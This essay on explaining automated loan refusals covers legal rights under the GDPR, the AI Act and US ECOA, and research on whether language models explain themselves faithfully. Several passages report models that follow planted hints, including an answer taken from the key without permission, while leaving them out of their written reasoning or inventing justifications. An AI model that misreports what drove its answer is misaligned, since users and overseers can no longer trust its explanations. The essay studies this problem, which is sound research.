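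Suppose a lender refuses everyone who scrolls through its online form in under nine seconds. The rule is easy to state and apply, and the lender can accurately tell a rejected applicant, "You would have got the loan if you had taken ten seconds." This explanation helps her get the loan next time, but it makes the model worse at predicting repayment, because she can scroll more slowly without becoming any more likely to repay.

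The only reason the lender can give is that fast scrollers have defaulted more often. That may be good enough for setting the lender's own budget, but the applicant can dispute it only by attacking the statistics or by claiming to be an exception, and she has no idea what would make her one. Somebody might explain the pattern by suggesting that fast scrollers don't read the terms. Selbst and Barocas warn against relying too much on such explanations, since people invent them easily and some real patterns are surprising.

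They recommend asking developers to document why they built the model as they did. This seems right for rules like the nine-second one, because it asks for reasons from the people who had them. The lender may be unable to say why scrolling predicts default, but it can say why it recorded scrolling, what it counted as a default, and whether it tested the rule on different kinds of applicants.

The bank's position is worse if the model relies on an algorithmic group with no name, such as a cluster of mouse movements whose boundary nobody can describe. Even the counterfactual is then useless to the applicant, because it is just a slightly different list of cursor positions. The bank could still defend using the model, but it couldn't give her a reason that mentions anything about her.

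### The case for a right to explanation

Kate Vredenburgh's 2022 defense of a right to explanation rests on people's interest in being able to argue their own case, which she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to know an institution's rules in advance so that they can plan to meet them. Afterwards, they need to know how the institution applied the rules to them so that they can point out mistakes and unfair treatment.

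This is why both conditions on a good answer matter. If the bank gives her a reason that played no part in the score, she will spend a year paying off debts and get 550 again. If it instead names something that affected the score but does nothing to justify it, she can act on that, but her only objection can be that it is strange.

Lenders often reply that people would game any rule they knew. This objection is serious for fraud detection, where the people most eager to learn a rule are the ones it is meant to catch, but weaker for credit, where some borrowers respond to a known rule by paying on time. Disclosure would ruin the nine-second rule because applicants could scroll slowly without becoming better risks. A lender's fear that disclosure would make a rule useless is therefore some evidence that the rule was a poor reason for refusing anyone.

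Another objection is that self-advocacy is hard work, and people with time and education will do it better. Lucie might be safer if a regulator inspected SmartCredit on behalf of every customer. Under Vredenburgh's argument, a regulator could supplement self-advocacy but could less easily replace it, because a regulator who checks a million scores won't know that Lucie's late card payments were her old bank's fault.

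### Whether proven reliability is enough

Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that the aims behind interpretability can be met in other ways. This is plausible for several of those aims. A regulator who suspects discrimination can compare refusals and repayments across groups without understanding the model's inner workings. An applicant who suspects a mistake in her file can ask to see the file. When someone demands that a model be opened, it is fair to ask what they want to find out and whether there is an easier way to do so.

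Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, defends computational reliabilism, the view that people may believe an output if the system behind it is reliable. He argues that accuracy alone does not make a system reliable. His example is a 2016 network that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" and scored 0.954 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. When its developers retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not just memorized the pictures. Durán still considers it unreliable. He points out that Ptolemy's astronomy also predicted well, and that developers can reach high accuracy by choosing the data and adjusting the settings.

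The example makes his view more attractive, because it shows that a reliabilist doesn't have to trust every model with a good score. It also shows that the view depends on some knowledge of what a model uses. Critics could object to the face network because they knew that its only inputs were faces. The bank can likewise ask whether SmartCredit's inputs, such as Twitter contacts, have any bearing on repayment, but it can't ask this about the mixtures the model computes from them.

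However, Durán asks when researchers may believe an output, not what an applicant is owed. Suppose the small network's estimates are perfectly reliable, so that 31 of every 100 applicants with an estimate of 31% would default. If the lender refuses all 100, it refuses 69 who would have repaid. Each of the 69 can accept that the estimate was correct and still want to know why the lender grouped her with the 31 who would have defaulted.

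Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should care more about whether a diagnostic system has proved accurate in careful tests than about whether anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and the mechanism of lithium is still uncertain. Plausible theories have also led doctors to use harmful treatments.

This is convincing for the melanoma network described earlier, but it doesn't apply well to lending. If a doctor tells a patient that a drug helps most people with her condition but nobody knows why, she has a good reason to take it, because she wants to get better. When a bank tells Lucie that SmartCredit is usually right, it is giving her the bank's reason for using SmartCredit. Her interests differ from the bank's, and she can't opt out of its decision the way a patient can refuse a drug.

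### The charge of a double standard

The philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues argued in 2019 that people expect more transparency from algorithms than from one another. People ask a loan officer for her reasons, not for an account of what happened in her brain, and the reasons she gives may not be what moved her. In a Swedish experiment published in 2005, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenters secretly handed them the other one. Many didn't notice, and they explained what they liked about a face they had rejected. If people accept reasons like these from a loan officer, it seems unfair to demand a complete and accurate account of a neural network.

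The charge is right about the common demand to see every step inside SmartCredit. No human assessor could give such a full account of their own decision, and the one Lucie's bank gave her didn't help. But Lucie was asking which considerations counted against her, and people routinely expect human officials to answer that question.

Human reasons can also be useful even if they are made up afterwards, because giving one creates a commitment. If a loan officer refuses Lucie "because you owe more than half your income", the officer's manager, and perhaps an ombudsman, can expect the officer to apply the same rule to the next applicant with the same debts. If the officer approves that applicant, Lucie has grounds for complaint. A bank that attaches an explanation to a network's output makes no such commitment unless it agrees to overrule the network whenever a later output conflicts with that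 explanation.

People can also fill in what an officer leaves unsaid better than what a network leaves unsaid. Officers make familiar kinds of mistakes, so "too much debt" tells an applicant roughly how similar cases would be decided, whereas networks can fail on cases that look ordinary to everyone. This is a reason to test a network's explanations more strictly than an officer's, so not every difference in standards is unfair. The Swedish experiment is also a reason to test officers more than banks usually do, for instance by giving them pairs of files that differ in one respect.

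### Explaining a machine by its beliefs and goals

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli puts human beings in the same class as convolutional networks. Both follow laws or formulas, but nobody can see how their parts combine to produce a particular decision. People still explain one another's decisions by citing beliefs and desires, as when someone says that a judge gave a light sentence because she believed the offender was sorry and wanted to rehabilitate him.

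The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance. He contrasts it with the physical stance, which predicts what a thing will do from the laws of physics, and the design stance, which predicts it from what the parts are for. His favorite example is a chess computer. Predicting its next move from its circuits would be hopeless, and it is much easier to treat the computer as a player that knows the rules and the position and wants to win. Dennett thinks people may use the stance on anything whose behavior it predicts well, without settling whether the machine really has beliefs.

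Zerilli argues that an explanation of this form is often enough for judging whether a decision was justified, provided it also matches what the system does. He defends such explanations even when no fuller account of the network's calculations supports them, but accepts that some cases require more depth.

The second condition matters most. "It believed you would probably default, and it wanted to avoid losses" has the right form, but it fits every refusal by every lender's model. "It believed you were overstretched" is better because it can turn out to be false. The earlier test on the small loan network supports it, because setting neuron A to zero lowers the estimate. If the estimate had stayed the same, an engineer should have rejected the explanation, however natural it sounded.

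A belief also needs content that a person can state. In Cappelen and Dever's story about a program trained to improve a bank's finances, everyone knows the program's goal, but nobody can say what it detects in the applications it refuses. Describing the program as an agent with beliefs doesn't tell us what it detects. For the nine-second rule, the best available belief is "fast scrollers default more often," which only repeats the statistic. So the proposal works well where a model's categories are close to human ones, but where they aren't, the belief it supplies doesn't give a reason for the decision, though it sounds like one.

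### What European law requires

In a Vienna case, a mobile phone company refused a woman, whom the court records call CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month, relying on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The agency's explanation did not account for the refusal. It told her it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting," and the score it sent her indicated very good credit.

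The case led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a judgment on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that the Court of Justice of the European Union issued on February 27, 2025. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that involve no human judgment and have legal or similarly serious effects. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that an earlier judgment had extended this to a score on which another company "draws strongly." Lucie would qualify, since no human took part in her refusal.

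An expert appointed in Vienna thought CK should receive the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. He also wanted her to see a year of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the agency's account. But the Court of Justice of the European Union held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The agency has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied," however complex the calculation, so that people can put their point of view and contest the decision.

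The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The judges ruled that a company must show a court or regulator the material it claims is secret, and that body then weighs the interests in each case. They rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

The judgment assumes that the procedure has a short, intelligible and accurate description, which research on neural networks does not guarantee. The words "actually applied" seem to exclude a surrogate that merely imitates the scores, and "concise" excludes the network itself. But the judges added that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation needs much less translation, because only the model's inputs need names. It may be the only answer an honest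 lender with an opaque network can give. Whether it lets someone contest a decision depends on the input, since Lucie could argue about a counterfactual that mentions her debts but hardly about one that mentions her scrolling.

The EU's AI Act adds another right. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask whoever used a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, which led AlgoSoc to ask what it adds to the GDPR. Most likely, it adds a right to explanations of decisions that a human helps make. If a loan officer had read Lucie's score and then refused her, the refusal might not have been fully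 automated, but it would still have been based on the system's output.

It is unclear when Article 86 begins to bind lenders. The AI Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A week earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, to December 2, 2027. Article 86 was not postponed, so on a plain reading it already applies, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk were. The amended Act also exempts most systems in use before the later date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. In December 2026, a bank could therefore argue that it owes Lucie nothing under Article 86 yet, and her lawyer could argue that the article already applies.

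Article 86 assumes that someone can name a decision's "main elements". That is easy if an officer weighed the score against Lucie's savings. It is unclear whether the bank could list "a score of 550" as the only element. The European consumer organization BEUC insists in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision, and a score alone wouldn't do that.

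### What American law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), a lender must state the specific principal reasons, and these must be factors it actually considered or scored. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons are meant to help people correct mistakes and improve their credit, and also to discourage discrimination, since a lender that has to explain itself will be less willing to use a forbidden ground. Cappelen and Dever list race and sex among the data that trained SmartCredit, and an accurate notice could expose a lender that relied on either.

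Under the official interpretation of the rules, a lender must disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with credit. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against her. The "reasons" the law requires are therefore what this report calls causes. An American lender could comply by telling an applicant that it refused her for scrolling too fast.

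The US rule therefore depends less than European law on whether people can make sense of a model, but more on whether a decision divides neatly into factors. A notice has to pick out the principal factors, which is simple for a scorecard, where each factor adds its own points. It is harder for a score that multiplies years in a job by savings, and harder still if SmartCredit spreads its assessment over thousands of inputs. Four accurate factors might then account for very little of the result. If what mattered was a combination of inputs with no name, naming only the largest input could be inaccurate. The CFPB concluded in 2022 that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender can't identify the specific reasons for a decision, and that lenders who rely on approximate explanations must be able to check their accuracy. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023)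 also told lenders not to pick reasons from a sample form if those weren't the real ones.

The agency withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with 65 other documents. According to the National Consumer Law Center's summary of the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the agency didn't question anything the documents said in that notice. The withdrawal removed the agency's advice about complex models, but the duty to give specific reasons remains because it comes from an act of Congress.

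In April 2026, the agency amended its lending rules in a way that affects what applicants can do with the reasons they receive. It had concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover unintentional discrimination, as KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the amendment in court. Under the new rule, an applicant might learn that a lender refused her because of a factor that mostly excludes people of her ethnicity, and still have no claim under that Act unless the lender intended the effect. She might have a claim under other laws, and KPMG notes that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages like Lucie's, is unchanged.

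## Explanations that language models give of themselves

Language models write in ordinary words, so one might be able to give Lucie the explanation that SmartCredit couldn't. Suppose her bank has a language model read each application, decide it and write a letter to the applicant. Lucie's letter gives high debts as the reason for her refusal. She would understand this reason and could dispute the figures. But the model might have written the same sentence if something else in her file, such as her address, had led to the refusal.

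### How a model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how it had worked this out, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the one, and added the tens.

The researchers had also traced which features inside the network led to the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes parallel paths. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. Another worked out the last digit from a memorized fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. Nothing the researchers traced corresponded to carrying a one.

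Anthropic suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but has to learn to do arithmetic internally without any such guide. Nothing in that training forces the explanation to match the calculation.

The model's explanation described a valid way to add, but not the one it used. The researchers could still describe the real process in simple words. So when a model's explanation of how it reached an answer is wrong, that isn't evidence that people can't describe the real process.

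Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that the features inside these models serve many of the functions that concepts serve for people. They still consider the models' understanding radically different from ours, because a model may run several mechanisms in parallel for one task. In the addition case, though, each path is familiar and only the combination is unusual. Beckmann and Queloz also expect some features to match no human concept, so one easy sum can't show that every process has such a simple description.

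Some causal evidence supports the description of the two paths. In a related task, the researchers replaced the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", and the last digit of the answer changed from 5 to 8, as expected from 9 + 9 = 18. But Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, so it may have missed other paths.

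### Whether written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Claude explained its addition after giving the answer. Many models now write out their reasoning first, in what researchers call a chain of thought. To test whether this reasoning is faithful, researchers plant an influence and check whether the model mentions it. In an early experiment of this kind, from 2023, biasing models toward wrong answers reduced their accuracy by as much as 36%, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026). The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

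Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic refined the test in 2025. They gave a model a multiple-choice question, then repeated it with a hint, such as an expert's supposed opinion. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, in 39%. When further training made models exploit hints more, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

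Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Depending on the model, they acknowledged the hint 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, and larger models did not do consistently better. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen's team had found. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, had found 59% for the same model, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model that wasn't trained to reason. Young's hints were more explicit than those of Chen's team, and his standard for acknowledging a hint was broader. Because the rate depends on the hints and the way of judging as well as the model, a bank can't use it to determine how faithful the model would be about loans.

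How the written reasoning is judged matters a great deal. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach its answer. He also used a second method, which accepted any reasoning that contained certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
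| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

If a model mentions the professor's opinion but then argues for the same answer on other grounds, the keyword method counts the explanation as faithful, but Claude Sonnet 4 probably wouldn't. Claude Sonnet 4's criterion is closer to what faithfulness means, since a passing mention doesn't reveal that the opinion changed the answer. Young concludes that models are least likely to acknowledge social pressure and most likely to acknowledge breaking rules. That holds only for Claude Sonnet 4's classifications, because under the keyword method, models acknowledged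 the professor's opinion more often than any other influence.

Young also compared the reasoning with the final reply, using keywords alone. The reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time and the reply about 28.6%. He suggests that models systematically suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that he asked them to select one answer, which doesn't require a long reply. Either way, the gap would matter to Lucie if the bank sent her only the reply.

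Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions and justifies each answer differently. For example, it might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse.

Training can make models mention hints more often. *CRoS* (2026) describes a number puzzle on which all seven models compared switched from the correct answer, 1, to the hinted answer, 0. Most of them invented a justification, but the model trained with the new method wrote that 0 would "match the provided answer". The benefit of such training may not extend far beyond questions with hints. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a method that improved results by 35 percentage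 points on those questions but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

### When the written steps do the work

A language model produces text piece by piece, and everything it has written becomes input for the next piece, so it can use the written steps in a chain of thought as a person uses scratch paper. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) goes too far when it argues that a chain of thought was never the model's own reasoning, only a verbal product that appears after or alongside the real computation.

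Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 by writing that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the total is 408. An experimenter changes 68 to 78 and lets the model continue. If it now writes 418, the answer depends on the written step, but if it still writes 408, it got the answer some other way. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors like this and finds that task difficulty affects how much the answer depends on the written steps. Research described in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* also suggests that answers depend more on written steps when problems need more computation and when models have been trained to reason.

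On easier tasks, the steps a model writes may not affect its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing long after their answer has stopped changing. A loan refusal may be more like an easy task than a long multiplication, because a model could reach the decision while processing the file and then write three paragraphs that don't affect it.

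A step can also mislead the reader even when it determines the answer. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, and told it that someone had got 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine, so it worked backward from 4 to get 0.8, presented this as the cosine, and multiplied it by 5. Changing the 0.8 would have changed the answer, so the step would probably pass the multiplication test. But the written calculation didn't show that the 0.8 came from the hint.

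### Asking a model about its internal states

Some researchers have tested a more basic ability, whether a model can report anything about its own internal state. This is hard to test because models learn from many human descriptions of inner life and can imitate them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, dealt with this by changing the internal state himself. He recorded a model's activations for text in capital letters and subtracted those for a control prompt, which left a vector for "all caps". He then added the vector to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported something related to loudness or shouting.

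Lindsey set four conditions for introspection. The report has to be accurate, and it has to depend on the state it describes. That dependence has to be internal, so a model that infers it is thinking about oceans from its own writing doesn't qualify. Finally, the model has to represent that it is in the state, rather than just have an impulse to say "ocean". This is why he asked whether the model noticed anything and counted only answers that reported an injected concept before naming it. He admits that his evidence for the last condition is indirect.

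With the best settings, Opus 4.1 met Lindsey's standard in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. Injections also didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions, so they hadn't just made it more agreeable. But the model often added details, such as how the thought felt, and Lindsey thinks it may have made these up.

Later experiments on other models support a limited version of his result. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), models usually answered that no concept had been injected, although the probabilities they gave to possible answers showed that the injection had registered. The paper also cites a critique that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a similar change to their input, so they may only be detecting that something is unusual. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found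 that results depended heavily on the prompt's wording, but that some evidence of introspection remained after its controls.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which light additional training raised detection to as much as 95.5%. The model named 71.2% of the concepts and had no false alarms. The paper presents this as a sign that models have more introspective ability than they normally show, but the training may instead have taught the model a new skill.

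None of these experiments tests the kind of report that Lucie needs. When a model reports that the concept of debt is active, it describes a state. To explain why she was refused, it would have to report that this state led to the refusal and that her address didn't.

### Turning activations into text

Instead of relying on a model's own reports, researchers can train other models to describe its activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The first turns a list of activations, h, into a few paragraphs of text. The second sees only the text and tries to rebuild the list as ĥ. Training makes the error as small as possible:

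$$\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2$$

The text has to carry information about the activations because the second model has no other input. The finished pairs of models recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The two models could have developed a private code that hid the information in word order or punctuation. To check, the researchers paraphrased the text, shuffled its points and translated it into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

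They also edited the text to see whether the original model's behavior would change, much as Hewitt's team tested a model's definitions of invented words. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the text indicated a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse, changed related words, and converted the original and edited texts back into activations. They added the difference to the model's own activations. When the added difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the method worked only about half the time.

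The descriptions also contain many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims that recurred across neighboring words were more likely to be true. But they could check only claims about the text the model was reading. When a description attributes a suspicion or a plan to the model, there is usually nothing to check it against. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that even an implausible description, such as one about dogs when the text is a recipe, might reflect something in the computation.

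Readable output doesn't show that the activations contain human concepts. The researchers first trained the describing model on ordinary summaries and then penalized it for drifting too far from readable language, so it would produce English whatever the activations contained. The 20% to 40% of variation that the text failed to recover might include distinctions people have no words for, or it might just reflect imperfect training.

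Karvonen and colleagues, who include three of the method's developers, tested whether such descriptions help anyone predict what a model will do. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B read a short program that returns a random whole number from 2 to 11, and wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 tries. The program called its two inputs "max" and "min", which suggested a range. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error only once in 30 tries, so they had found a cause that anyone can understand without looking inside the network.

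Researchers collected many such cases and asked another AI model to predict which edits would change the behavior. It did no better with descriptions of the activations than with the conversation alone, and two other tools, including sparse autoencoders, didn't help either. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. In earlier tests, the tools did help researchers find odd habits deliberately trained into a model, but they seem to be better at showing what is present in a network than what caused its behavior.

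### People also explain themselves by theory

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't observe the causes of their own behavior. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favored the pair on the far right. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson thought people answer such questions from shared theories about the usual causes of behavior, such as the idea that shoppers choose stockings for their quality. As further evidence, they noted that people who only heard about a situation gave much the same explanations as those who had been in it.

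Claude's claim that it adds by carrying the one fits this pattern, because that is the common theory of how anyone adds. Karvonen and colleagues made a similar comparison with an outsider. They trained a model to predict how edits to a prompt would change its own behavior, then trained a different model on the same data about the first one. The second model predicted the first one's behavior just as well, so an outsider could learn whatever the first model had learned about itself.

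When people explain how they added two numbers, they draw on a theory based on how people add, so someone who reports carrying the one has often done so. A language model learns the same theory from human writing and applies it to itself, though it may add differently. Its explanation could therefore be wrong in cases where a person's would be right.

Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people know a good deal about their current sensations, feelings and plans, even when they don't know what caused them. The models Lindsey tested reported an injected concept only about a fifth of the time, even with the best settings. So models seem to know much less about their current states than Nisbett and Wilson thought people know about theirs.

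As critics of a double standard argue, people may give reasons as unreliable as a model's, but a bank can check a model's reasons much more cheaply than a loan officer's. Researchers can run the same model 30 times with one detail changed, whereas they can't have a shopper choose for the first time again with the stockings in a different order. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation of a model at one or two dollars.

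### What plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness require

An explanation is plausible if it fits what its audience already believes about how things of that kind happen. Language models are very good at producing plausible explanations because they learn from ones that people wrote for one another. The plausibility of a model's explanation is therefore almost no evidence that it is true.

A faithful explanation names only factors that helped produce the output and omits none that mattered as much. If the bank's model refused Lucie because of both her debts and her address, a letter that mentions only the debts is accurate but misleading. The bank could test the letter by giving the model her file again with lower debts, then with a different address, and then with both changes. The combined test is needed because either fact alone might have been enough for a refusal.

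How useful an explanation is depends on who is asking and why. "Carry the one" helps a child who is learning to add, but not an engineer who wants to know how Claude adds. Karvonen and colleagues judge explanations by whether they help someone predict a model's behavior. When they trained models to explain their own behavior, the same explanations improved the predictions of weaker AI models but misled stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

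Lucie can't check whether her letter is faithful because she can't rerun the bank's model. The bank can rerun it and should check the letter before sending it. If SmartCredit calculates the score and the language model only writes the letter, the bank has to run the tests on SmartCredit. A language model that sees just Lucie's file and her score of 550 can only guess why SmartCredit gave her that score.
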